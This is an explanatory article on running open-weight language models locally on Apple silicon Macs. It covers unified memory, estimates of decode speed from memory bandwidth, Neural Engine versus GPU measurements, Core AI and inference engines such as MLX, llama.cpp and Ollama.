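# Apple's Neural Engine and unified memory as a platform for running AI models locally

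## What lets a Mac hold and run a large language model?

Apple silicon is the family of processors that Apple designs for its phones, tablets and computers. Macs began using it in 2020, with the M1. Each Mac chip combines a general-purpose processor (the CPU), a graphics processor (the GPU) and the Neural Engine, a separate accelerator for neural networks that first appeared in the iPhone in 2017. All three share a single pool of memory, which Apple calls unified memory.

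Many developers and hobbyists now use Macs to run open-weight language models, whose trained weights anyone can download. A model on someone's own computer needs no account or internet connection, and the company that trained it can neither see what the owner does with it nor switch it off. Which models a Mac can run, and how fast, therefore matters for policy as well as for shoppers. When Apple (2026) announced its M6 laptop in October, it credited the Neural Engine and new units in the GPU with making the machine a better platform for AI, but memory matters more for running open language models.

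### Weights, tokens and two kinds of work

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are fixed by training. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. To produce a token, the computer multiplies a numerical representation of the text by the weights, one layer after another.

This work has two phases. During prefill, the computer processes the whole prompt together. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so with a 4,096-token prompt the computer can do about 8,000 operations with a weight it fetches from memory once. Arithmetic therefore takes up nearly all the time. Decode generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The computer does only two operations with each weight it fetches, so the processor spends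 most of its time waiting for memory. In Apple's developer talk *Accelerate your machine learning workloads with the M5 and A19 GPUs*, an Apple engineer calls prefill compute-bound and decode memory-bound. The user notices prefill as the pause before any text appears, called the time to first token, and decode as the speed of the text after that.

Software stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values") so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (Barrios, 2026) notes that it can reach tens of gigabytes for long contexts.

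Quantization helps make large models practical on small machines by storing each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, but most people who run models at home use versions with about 4 bits, which lose some quality. A "4-bit" model takes about 4.5 bits per weight because the file also stores scaling factors shared by small groups of weights. If each group of 64 weights has two 16-bit factors, these factors add half a bit per weight.

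A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Its layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion weights and uses about 3.3 billion per token. All the experts normally have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones.

### One pool of memory instead of two

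A PC with a separate graphics card has two memories. The CPU uses system memory, which is large but fairly slow, while the card has its own memory (VRAM), which is fast but small. A PCIe link connects the two. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports that this link carries 32 to 64 GB/s. By comparison, data moves between a top card's processor and its VRAM at roughly 1,800 GB/s.

To run a model on such a PC, the program loads the file from disk into system memory and copies the weights across the link to the card, whose GPU computes from its own memory. If the whole model fits there, the copy happens once, at the start, and hardly matters afterwards. If the model is too big, part of it stays in system memory, and for every token either those weights must cross the link or the CPU must do that part of the calculation.

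On a Mac, the program loads the model file into unified memory, and the GPU reads the weights there without needing a separate copy. *GreenBench* (2026), a study of energy use on a laptop with an M4 Pro and 48 GB of memory, reports that 4-bit models of up to roughly 30 billion parameters run without manual memory management. For large models, avoiding the copy matters less than avoiding a separate, smaller limit on GPU memory, so a Mac with 128 GB can give most of it to the GPU.

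Graphics processors in cheap laptops have shared system memory with the CPU for decades. The larger Apple chips differ in memory capacity and in memory bandwidth, which is the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read or write.

Unified memory has drawbacks. macOS, the browser and every other open program share the same memory, so a 16 GB laptop cannot hold a 16 GB model. The owner cannot add memory later, because Apple builds it into the chip package. Buyers must therefore guess their needs at purchase, and can choose only from what Apple offers at the time. 9to5Mac reports that the M3 Ultra was once available with up to 512 GB, but that Apple cut the options to 96 GB alone during the recent memory shortage.

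| Chip | Year | Largest memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2020 | 16 GB | 68 GB/s |
| M4 | 2024 | 32 GB | 120 GB/s |
| M5 | 2025 | 32 GB | 153 GB/s |
| M6 | 2026 | 32 GB | 170 GB/s |
| M5 Pro | 2026 | 64 GB | 307 GB/s |
| M5 Max | 2026 | 128 GB | 614 GB/s |
| M3 Ultra | 2025 | 512 GB | over 800 GB/s |
| M5 Ultra | 2026 | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s |

The figures for the M6 and M5 Ultra come from Apple's announcement of the chips (Apple, 2026), those for the M5 Max from Apple's *Mac Studio* product page, those for the M3 Ultra from Apple (2025), and those for the M5 Pro from Tom's Hardware (2026). A chip's tier makes far more difference than its year. The M6 has two and a half times the bandwidth of the M1, while the M5 Ultra has seven times the bandwidth of the M6 and sixteen times the memory. The larger M5 chips will probably stay at the top for a while, since MacRumors expects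 no M6 Pro or M6 Max (*Which Macs Will Get an M6 Chip and Which Won't?*, 2026). For models too large even for 512 GB, Apple supports linking several Mac Studio desktops by cable, and says a cluster of four is up to three times as fast as a single machine (Apple, 2026).

### Two rules of thumb

The memory that a model needs follows from the size of its file. Eight bits make a byte, so:

memory in GB ≈ billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + KV cache + overhead

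Qwen3-8B, a widely used small model, has 8.2 billion parameters. Its weights take about 4.6 GB when quantized to 4.5 bits each, compared with 16.4 GB at the original 16 bits. According to the model's published dimensions, each of its 36 layers stores eight keys and eight values in the KV cache for every token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers at two bytes per number, so the cache takes about 147 kilobytes per token, or 0.6 GB for 4,096 tokens. At 32,000 tokens it reaches 4.7 GB, slightly more than the quantized weights.

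For decode speed, the reasoning starts from the fact that the computer must read all the active weights once per token. It cannot finish a token sooner than it can finish the reading, which gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth in GB/s ÷ GB read per token

An M4 reads 120 GB/s, so with 4.6 GB to read for each token, it can produce at most about 26 tokens per second. An M5, at 153 GB/s, can reach 33, and an M6 about 37. Long texts lower this limit because decode also has to read the KV cache. With 32,000 tokens of context, the M5's limit for this model falls from 33 to about 16. In *M5 Apple Silicon*, the analyst Max Weinbach (2025) reports this kind of slowdown in a test of Qwen3 8B on an M5, where speed dropped from 8.65 tokens per second after a 19,000-token prompt to 5.8 after one of 32,000.

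A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its weights but reads only some of them for each token. At 4.5 bits, the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B take up about 17.2 GB, nearly four times as much as those of Qwen3-8B. But it reads only 3.3 billion active weights per token, or about 1.9 GB, so its upper limit on an M5 is about 82 tokens per second, compared with 33 for Qwen3-8B.

The next table compares the ceiling on decode speed, calculated at 4.5 bits per weight, with the speeds that three research teams measured using Apple's MLX software. The M4 Pro and M4 Max in the table have memory bandwidths of 273 and 546 GB/s.

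| 4-bit model | Chip | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | M4 Max | 118 | 80 | Barrios |
| Llama-3.3-70B | M4 Pro | 7 | 5.1 | Javat and Kazakov |
| Llama-3.3-70B | M3 Ultra | 21 | 13.1 | Javat and Kazakov |
| Qwen3.6-27B | M5 Pro | 20 | 18.4 | Waschkowski and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | M4 Max | 294 | 107 | Barrios |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | M5 Pro | 165 | 98 | Waschkowski and colleagues |

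The M5 Pro rows come from *BaseRT* (Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann, 2026). The dense models, which use every weight for every token, reach 64 to 91% of the ceiling, which is good for such a quick estimate. The rule works much less well for the mixture-of-experts model, which falls far short of its own ceiling. That model still decodes over five times as fast as the dense Qwen3.6-27B on the same M5 Pro, although the two files are similar in size.

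Sparse models require so little data to be read per token that other delays take up a larger share of the time. Javat and Kazakov found that the M4 Pro decoded Qwen3-Next-80B, a sparse model with about 3 billion active parameters, at 52.3 tokens per second, while the M3 Ultra, with three times the bandwidth, reached 49.1. They suspect the connection between the M3 Ultra's two pieces of silicon and the older design of its cores, but they tested neither explanation. Extra bandwidth reliably speeds up dense models but may help sparse ones very little.

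### Apple's test of the M4 against the M5

The M5 offers a cleaner check because it increased arithmetic speed and bandwidth by very different amounts. Its bandwidth rose by 28%. Its GPU gained what Apple calls Neural Accelerators, which are units inside each GPU core that only multiply matrices. Despite the name, they are separate from the Neural Engine. The engineer in Apple's talk says they make matrix multiplication four to eight times faster, depending on the number format. If prefill depends on arithmetic and decode on bandwidth, prefill should become several times faster and decode about a quarter faster.

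Apple ran the comparison on two MacBook Pros, one with each chip and both with 24 GB of memory. It tested six model configurations: Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion at 4 bits, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Every prompt was 4,096 tokens long, and every answer was 128 tokens.

| Model | Time to first token, M5 speedup | Decode, M5 speedup | Memory used |
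|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16-bit | 3.57× | 1.27× | 4.40 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, 16-bit | 3.62× | 1.24× | 17.46 GB |
| Qwen3-8B, 4-bit | 3.97× | 1.24× | 5.61 GB |
| Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | 4.06× | 1.19× | 9.16 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b, 4-bit | 3.33× | 1.24× | 12.08 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit | 3.52× | 1.25× | 17.31 GB |

The M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times faster, but decoding was only 19 to 27% faster, slightly less than the increase in bandwidth. The memory column also supports the first rule. For Qwen3-8B at 4 bits, the estimate is 4.6 GB for weights plus 0.6 GB for cache, or 5.2 GB in total, and Apple measured 5.61 GB.

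Faster multiplication greatly shortened the wait for the first token but barely sped up the tokens after it. The M5 took a little under ten seconds to produce the first token with the 14-billion-parameter model. Reading that model's 8.3 GB of weights takes about a twentieth of a second, so almost all of the wait was calculation.

Apple was testing its own product, and the M5 also has larger caches and faster cores than the M4, so the comparison alone cannot show that the Neural Accelerators caused the prefill gain. Weinbach's test mostly isolates their effect. He ran the same model on the same M5 with software that ignored the accelerators and then with an early version that used them. With the 19,000-token prompt, prefill went from 158 to 579 tokens per second and decode from 8.2 to 8.65. With 32,000 tokens, prefill roughly tripled and decode barely changed. The test covered just two prompts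 on one machine, but only the software changed between runs. Waschkowski and colleagues wrote a program that sends prefill to the accelerators and leaves ordinary decode on the older code because, they explain, the accelerators cannot speed up a phase that is waiting on memory.

The benefit of a newer chip therefore depends on the job. The M5 is a large upgrade for someone who gives the model a long report or a folder of code and wants a brief reply, but a modest one for short questions with long answers. The M6 continues this pattern on a smaller scale. It has nearly 30% more peak GPU compute for AI than the M5, and *M6 MacBook Pro vs M5 MacBook Pro* (Christoffel, 2026) lists its bandwidth as 170 GB/s, compared with 153 GB/s for the M5.

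### Against a graphics card

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, about 1.5 times that of the M5 Ultra. By the speed rule, it should be faster than any Mac on any model that fits in its memory. It was faster when Javat and Kazakov ran GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion parameters, at 151 tokens per second on the card and 55 on an M3 Ultra, even though the card ran a more precise version with about 6 bits per weight.

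Llama-3.3-70B at 4 bits takes around 40 GB, which does not fit in the RTX 5090's memory. With a quarter of the model left to the CPU and system memory, the card managed 2.3 tokens per second. The M3 Ultra reached 13.1, and even the M4 Pro, a mid-range chip with less than a sixth of the card's bandwidth, reached 5.1. The gap was wider for Qwen3-Next-80B, which ran at 4.7 tokens per second on the card and about 50 on the Macs. At roughly 3 bits per weight, the Llama model fits on the card and runs at 46.5 tokens per second, far faster than on either Mac, but with a greater loss of quality, which Javat and Kazakov did not measure. Macs can also have too little memory, and an M2 Max with 32 GB ran out on both models.

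Javat and Kazakov blame the collapse on the PCIe link, but slow system memory is at least as likely a cause, because by their own description the CPU computes the layers that do not fit on the card. The size of the penalty also varies a good deal. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*, a card with only 16 GB ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a 65 GB model, at 12.45 tokens per second with 78% of the work on the CPU. Because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, the CPU reads few weights for each token. A PC with plenty of ordinary memory therefore competes better with a Mac on sparse models than the Llama result suggests.

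Buyers can also get a graphics card with more memory. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) tested a 128 GB MacBook Pro with models of 64 to 85 GB, including the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 69.6 GB. It names Nvidia's 96 GB RTX Pro 6000 as the only single workstation card that can hold the larger of these models.

The Mac is more energy-efficient than a high-end graphics card, though probably by less than the most quoted figure. Javat and Kazakov report that the M3 Ultra generates up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Since the RTX 5090 also generated 70% more tokens per second, it would have had to draw nearly 40 times as much power as the M3 Ultra. Even if the card drew its full rated 575 watts, the M3 Ultra would have drawn only about 15 watts, which is hard to believe for the largest chip Apple then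 sold when it is under load.

Memory bandwidth and capacity do not always determine which machine finishes a job first, even when both have unified memory. Tom's Hardware ran gpt-oss-120b on an M4 Max and on Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small desktops. Each processed a 2,048-token prompt on top of about 32,000 tokens of earlier context, then generated a 1,024-token answer. The M4 Max decoded faster, but the GB10 processed the prompt so much more quickly that it finished well ahead and used less energy in total. The M4 Max has no Neural Accelerators in its GPU. Its successor, the M5 Max, does, and Apple measured its prompt processing at up to 3.9 times the M4 Max's speed.

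## What does the Neural Engine do, and why do most open language models run on the GPU?

Most programs that run open language models on a Mac use the GPU and leave the Neural Engine idle, even though Apple built it for neural networks. This is partly because of the Neural Engine's hardware and partly because of the software developers use to access it.

### From face recognition to 38 trillion operations per second

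Apple introduced the Neural Engine in 2017 with the A11 Bionic iPhone chip, where it was best known for recognizing the owner's face. It now does much of the everyday recognition in Apple's systems, such as finding people in photos and turning speech into text.

Spencer Bryngelson's guide *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), which is based on reverse engineering, describes the Neural Engine as a fixed-function matrix accelerator. Its circuits do little besides multiply and add 16-bit numbers. They follow a program compiled in advance, which cannot choose its next steps based on values that arise while it runs. This fixed design lets the engine use very little power.

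Image and speech recognition suit such a design because their inputs can have a fixed size and the computer does a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches. On an M1-generation chip, Bryngelson found that the Neural Engine ran a typical image-processing layer 3.8 times as fast as the GPU and about nine times as efficiently. Argmax, which sells speech recognition software, reports that its transcription program reached over 15 trillion operations per second on an iPhone 16 Pro, out of a theoretical maximum of 17.5 trillion.

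Apple advertises the engine by its peak number of operations per second, which was 15.8 trillion for the M2 and 38 trillion for the M4. Much of that increase comes from Apple counting 16-bit operations for the M2 and 8-bit operations for the M4. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) explains that the M4's engine converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them, and puts its real peak at about 19 trillion. For the M6, Apple lists a "Dual 16-core Neural Engine".

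Even an accurate peak figure would be a poor guide to how fast a language model generates text. Qwen3-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token. An M4's memory can supply the weights for at most 26 tokens per second, which requires 0.4 trillion operations per second, or about 1% of the advertised figure. Peak arithmetic speed matters more for prefill, but the GPU's peak is higher.

### Core ML and Core AI

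Apple publishes no instruction set or driver interface for the Neural Engine, so developers reach it through Apple's frameworks. Since 2017 the main one has been Core ML. A developer converts a trained model into Core ML's format, and Core ML then splits it into segments and assigns each to the CPU, GPU or Neural Engine. Apple does not disclose how Core ML chooses, and the app gets no report of where each segment ran. Developers can exclude processors, for example by allowing only the CPU and Neural Engine, but Core ML can still run the whole model on the CPU.

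Apple has favored the GPU in its advice on running large models. In a guide to running Llama 3.1 8B through Core ML on an M1 Max, Apple chose the GPU because it offered the best combination of computing speed and memory bandwidth.

Apple announced the newer framework, Core AI, in June 2026 and has since shipped it with version 27 of its operating systems. *Meet Core AI* (Levine, 2026), an introduction by an engineer on the project, says that the framework already runs Apple's own on-device AI features and can handle models of up to 70 billion parameters. Core AI accepts inputs of varying length and can keep a KV cache in place between steps.

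Core AI also gives developers more control over compilation. A model has to be "specialized", or compiled for the device and system version, before it can run. This can take a long time for a large model, so an app can do it ahead of the first use, and the developer can do part of it before shipping the app. Apple's *Core AI Models* provides recipes for converting popular open models. Apple's *Core AI* documentation still directs developers to Core ML for decision trees and other models that are not neural networks. Apps that support systems older than version 27 also need Core ML.

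A developer can ask Core AI to prefer the Neural Engine but cannot require it. During the first beta, a developer complained on Apple's forum that a model meant for the Neural Engine sometimes ran on the GPU. In the reply, *Compute unit specification for function runs*, an Apple engineer explained that Core AI uses the Neural Engine for every operation that can run there and falls back to the GPU or CPU for the rest. The only restriction developers could enforce was to use the CPU alone. The beta therefore gave them less control over processor choice than Core ML, which can at least exclude the GPU. Developers could record a trace showing which processors a model used, but not which one ran each operation.

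Developers who have converted open models for Core AI have chosen different processors for phones and Macs. The instructions in *Qwen3-8B*, a model page on the sharing site Hugging Face, set the Neural Engine as the preferred processor for the iPhone version. The instructions in *Qwen3.8-27B* set the GPU as the preferred processor for a much larger model on a Mac. Two examples do not establish a general practice, but measurements of the two processors suggest good reasons for the difference.

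### The two processors on the same chip

When a model runs slowly through Core ML, the cause could be the Neural Engine or the way Core ML runs the model. To separate the two, *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) bypassed Core ML and sent programs directly to the Neural Engine on an M5 Pro. It also ran the same 16-bit calculations on the chip's GPU using MLX, Apple's open-source framework, which does not use the Neural Engine.

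| Measurement on an M5 Pro | Neural Engine | GPU | Matters most for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of matrix multiplication | 10.2 TFLOP/s | 30.9 TFLOP/s | Prefill |
| Reading weights | 130–143 GB/s | up to 221 GB/s | Decode |
| Separate operations on activations | about 24 GB/s | 230 GB/s | Steps between multiplications |
| Power when multiplying matrices of size 4,096 | 9.5 W | 53.3 W | Heat and battery life |
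| Decode speed of a small test model | 115 tokens/s | 200 tokens/s | Speed of the answer |
| Decode speed per watt | 35.9 tokens/s | 19.3 tokens/s | Battery life |

A TFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Prefilling a 4,096-token prompt with Qwen3-8B takes about 67 trillion operations, so at peak speed it would take at least 6.6 seconds on the Neural Engine and 2.2 seconds on the GPU. The real gap could be larger, because the GPU keeps its speed as matrices grow from size 2,048 to 6,144, while the Neural Engine peaks at 2,048 and loses more than half its speed by 6,144 because the data no longer fit in its on-chip memory.

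Decode speed is limited by how fast each processor can read the weights. The chip's memory can deliver 307 GB/s, but neither the GPU nor the Neural Engine gets all of it, and the Neural Engine gets less than half. Unified memory therefore lets the Neural Engine access a large model, but not at full bandwidth.

Bryngelson's test model had eight layers and about 600 million weights, totaling 1.2 GB. Dividing the reading speeds in the table by that size predicts about 119 tokens per second on the Neural Engine and 184 on the GPU, close to the measured 115 and 200. The same calculation can suggest which processor ran a model when that isn't reported. The *Qwen3-8B* page lists its Mac version at 94.1 tokens per second on an M4 Max. Even at 4 bits per weight, that speed requires reading roughly 350 GB/s or more, over twice what the Neural Engine reached on the M5 Pro, so the model almost certainly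 ran on the GPU.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes from its input. Between the large multiplications, a language model rescales and combines activations in many small operations. If a program sends these operations to the Neural Engine one at a time, they run at about a tenth of the GPU's speed. They add very little time when the compiler merges them with the multiplications into one program. Bryngelson did this for the whole test model, and estimates that sending each operation separately would have limited decoding to about 80 tokens per second.

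Battery life depends on energy, which is power multiplied by time. With matrices of size 4,096, the Neural Engine draws less than a fifth of the GPU's power but takes 3.6 times as long, so it uses about 36% less energy. In decode it saves more, using 28 millijoules per token compared with about 52 for the GPU.

This advantage depends on how people use the model. When the computer answers 32 requests at once, the GPU is more efficient as well as faster, but someone using their own laptop usually sends one request at a time. Long conversations can also remove the advantage if the program sends the KV cache to the engine again for every token. In tests, the advantage had then disappeared by about 1,300 tokens. When the cache stayed in the engine's buffers, the advantage lasted up to 2,048 tokens, the longest length tested.

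Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 8 made the Neural Engine only 7% faster, because its circuits for unpacking compressed weights could not keep up. A 4-bit format with a different unpacking method reached 203 tokens per second, matching the GPU at 16 bits. Bryngelson did not test the GPU at 4 bits, but 4-bit weights would probably speed it up too.

These results come from one computer and one small model with random weights, and the power readings are Apple's software estimates. The exact ratios may not hold for other chips or models. The decode result is still good evidence that Core ML is not the only obstacle, because the GPU outperformed the Neural Engine by 74% when Core ML was not involved.

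### Compiled programs and missing operations

The Neural Engine is also awkward to program. Kumaresan built Orion, an open-source system that runs and trains language models on the engine through Apple's private interfaces, and lists 20 restrictions on programming it. The compiler rejects a basic operation that joins two blocks of numbers, as well as very wide layers, such as one with an output for each of 32,000 possible tokens. The engine also ignores the mask that stops a model from using later tokens. It reports no error when this happens, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

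Having to fix the size of every input in advance is a particular problem for language models, because prompts vary in length and the text grows with every token. Orion compiles separate versions for prompts of 32, 64, 128 tokens and so on, up to 1,024. During decoding, it pads the single new token to 16 positions.

Large models also take a long time to compile. *Model Card for Qwen3.8-27B (Core ML, Apple Neural Engine, 6-bit)* describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted for the Neural Engine. It takes around fifteen minutes to compile on first launch, though later launches are fast. The model's files total about 20 GB, and the engine has to read nearly all of them for each token. At the 143 GB/s measured on the M5 Pro, that would allow about seven tokens per second, before any gain from the smaller drafting model included with the main one.

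Each time a program hands work to the engine, it also incurs a short delay. Orion ran GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, at 170 tokens per second on an M4 Max, while the same chip's CPU reached 283. Kumaresan attributes the gap to the time spent passing data to and from the engine, and the timings support this. GPT-2's weights take up about 0.25 GB, which the M5 Pro's engine could read in under 2 milliseconds, but Orion took nearly 6 milliseconds per token. Bryngelson's single merged program spent less than 1% of each token's time on this delay, so better software can remove most of it, but software cannot raise the engine's reading speed.

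Training is harder still, because the compiler builds the weights into the program and training changes them at every step. Recompiling took Orion 4.2 seconds per step. Kumaresan found a way to replace the weight files and reload the program in half a second, and used it to train a model with 110 million parameters for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. The run showed that training on the engine can be stable, which it had not been in earlier attempts, but the model learned very little. The paper gives the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, as 8.9 in one place and 9.6 in another, while guessing evenly among 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4.

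### Where the Neural Engine does better

Mixture-of-experts models should be among the worst fits for the Neural Engine, since nobody knows in advance how many tokens each expert will receive. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (Benazir and Lin, 2026) presents NPUMoE, a system that works around this. It runs sample texts through the model to find the busiest experts, then gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens, with more for the busy ones. It fills empty places with zeros. If an expert receives too many tokens, it skips those that seem least important.

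NPUMoE also combines several experts into one program, which reduces the time lost to starting programs. The Neural Engine runs the attention layers and the frequently used experts. The CPU chooses the experts for each token and can run the rarely used ones, for which starting a program on the Neural Engine would take longer than the calculation.

On an M2 Ultra running Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, this cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.32 to 5.55 and energy per token by a factor of 1.81 to 7.37. Accuracy on four tests fell by about 1% at most, although the experts skipped 11% to 22% of the tokens sent to them.

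NPUMoE's largest gain, a factor of 5.55, was over Core ML's default scheduling, which was slower than the CPU alone because it spent so much time passing work back and forth. Against the CPU alone, NPUMoE was 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. None of the three systems used the GPU, so the results do not show that a Mac owner should move a model from the GPU to the Neural Engine. Benazir and Lin argue that the GPU should stay free for drawing the screen and running other apps. That is a reasonable goal on a phone or a busy laptop, but less so on a Mac Studio bought to run models.

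The case for using the Neural Engine is stronger on phones because heat slows them down. In *iPhone on-device LLM*, the developer Daisuke Majima ran the same 4-bit Gemma model in several programs on an iPhone 17 Pro, generating text for ten minutes with each. The programs that used the GPU started fastest but lost more than half their speed within about a minute as the phone heated up. The Neural Engine version started slowest but barely slowed down, so it overtook them. A Mac with a fan can remove far more heat, so this result is little evidence of how desktops would perform.

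The Neural Engine can draw less power than the GPU and still use more energy if it takes longer to do the same work. Hoxton Macs, a computer reseller, reports another of Majima's tests, on an M4 Max, in which a model converted through Core ML to run on the engine drew 12.7 watts, about half as much as MLX on the GPU. But it was so much slower that it used 0.48 joules per token, compared with 0.24 for MLX. Apple's own model, which Majima lists as running on the Neural Engine, used only 0.11 joules per token, though the engine may not account for all of the savings because the model is different. The gap between the two Neural Engine results is consistent with Bryngelson's finding that how a developer packages a model can determine whether the engine saves energy at all.

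### How Apple designs its own models

Apple can design a model, its compression and the chip together. Its 2025 on-device model had about 3 billion parameters. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025), Apple reduced the data the model must store and read by training it to work with 2-bit weights and having parts of it share a KV cache. Apple also opened the model to app developers through a framework called Foundation Models (Apple, 2025).

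The 2026 generation, which Apple built in collaboration with Google, includes a new 3-billion-parameter model and a larger one called AFM 3 Core Advanced. The larger model has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It can run with only some of its weights in memory, whereas an ordinary mixture-of-experts model needs all of them there. At 4 bits per weight, 20 billion parameters would take 10 GB, a large share of the memory in a phone or small laptop, while 4 billion would take 2 GB.

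Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, which also holds the device's apps and photos. Flash is too slow to supply a new set of experts for every token, so the model chooses them once for the whole prompt. A small part of the model, which is always active, reads the prompt and selects the experts. The device copies them into memory and combines them with shared weights to form a compact dense model that writes the answer. During a long answer, the model occasionally selects experts again. Apple also sets the number of active parameters for each task, and uses 1 billion for dictation and for reading text aloud.

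Apple says it optimized the model for its most capable chips, but doesn't say which processor runs it. Core AI can use the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine. The design mainly addresses limited memory capacity, which would be a problem on any of the three. Open models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B choose new experts for every token, so they would probably need further training to run from flash in the same way.

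## How well do MLX and other programs run open models on a Mac?

A downloaded model is a set of files, and running it requires a program called an inference engine. The engines for Macs differ most in how well they handle several requests at once and how much memory they leave for other programs. Some also make a model's answers worse than they should be.

### How MLX works

Apple released MLX in December 2023 as an open-source library for calculating with large arrays of numbers, such as a model's weights. In PyTorch, the most widely used library of this kind, each array belongs to a particular device, so a program on a PC has to copy an array to the graphics card before the card can use it. An MLX array isn't tied to a device, so the developer chooses a processor for each operation. For example, the CPU can add two arrays and the GPU can then multiply the result by a third without any copying.

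MLX also uses lazy evaluation. When a program requests a multiplication, MLX adds it to a graph of pending operations and waits to compute it until the program uses the value, for instance to display a word. MLX therefore never computes results that go unused. Developers can have MLX merge small operations from the graph into one GPU program, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. While the GPU works on one token, the CPU can prepare the graph for the next.

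MLX has quantization built in. By default it stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, which takes 4 bits, and gives each group of 64 weights a starting value and a step size. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The sixteen levels are then 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes level 8, which stands for −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10. The GPU converts the compressed weights as it multiplies and never has to fetch the full-size weights from memory, so quantization speeds up decode as well as saving space.

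MLX LM, a companion package, runs language models. Given the name of a model on Hugging Face, it downloads the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It reads the model's architecture from the configuration, builds the layers using its own code for that architecture, and loads the weights into them. It then puts the user's prompt into the model's chat format, runs prefill in chunks and generates tokens until the model produces an end marker. Another command converts and quantizes models published at 16 bits. A model with a new architecture won't run until someone writes MLX code for it.

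### llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, a few weeks after Meta announced its first Llama model. It was written in plain C and C++ and used 4-bit weights, so it could run the model on a MacBook's CPU without other software. Contributors later added support for GPUs from Apple, Nvidia and others. They also added GGUF, a file format that holds a model's weights, tokenizer and settings together.

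Many people use llama.cpp through another program. Ollama downloads a model with one command and runs it in the background, where other apps can send it requests. *GreenBench*, which used Ollama with llama.cpp, notes that Ollama defaults to a 4-bit format. LM Studio is a desktop app with a chat window that can run models with either llama.cpp or MLX. The speed of such apps depends mostly on the engine they use, but their own settings can affect the answers.

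### Nine engines on one Mac

*SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested nine engines on an M5 Pro with 64 GB of memory. Two of its five authors work at EXO Labs, whose software for linking Macs is not one of the nine but appears in a separate test of two machines.

The study focuses on agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. A single coding agent can send a local model 4 to 16 requests at once, so even a Mac with one user may need to handle parallel work. Zhang and colleagues tested the engines with 100 chat prompts of up to 3,500 tokens and 100 agent prompts of up to 8,900 tokens, keeping 1, 8 or 16 requests running at a time. Every engine ran Qwen3-0.6B at 16 bits. The model's weights take up only about 1.2 GB, so differences in memory use come mostly from the engines.

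The study set three requirements for an engine. It had to complete at least 90 of 100 requests at every level on both sets of prompts, run two newer models (Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-4-E4B), and match the output quality of the same models on an Nvidia A100, a data-center card. In the quality test, the models sorted 1,146 reports of supply-chain incidents into eight categories, with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

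| Engine | Completed enough requests | Matched Nvidia's quality | Models it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| vllm-metal | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| oMLX | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| SGLang | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| vllm-mlx | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Ollama | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| MLX LM | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| mistral.rs | No | Too slow to test | 1 of 3 |

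Only llama.cpp, vllm-metal and oMLX passed all three. Apple's MLX LM completed just 2 of 100 agent requests when sixteen ran at once. Its scores of 70 at the lower levels are less worrying because the test counted some valid tool calls as failures.

Without worked examples, Ollama did as well as the Nvidia reference, but with five examples it scored 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for the reference. The likely cause is how Ollama's template arranges multiple examples, though Zhang and colleagues did not confirm this. Ollama was among the fastest engines on chat prompts, so a ranking by speed alone would not have revealed the problem.

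Processing requests in parallel should make better use of a GPU during decode, when it otherwise spends most of its time waiting for memory. If sixteen conversations each need their next token, the GPU can read each weight from memory once and use it for all sixteen. Total output can rise several-fold before arithmetic or reading the KV caches becomes the limit.

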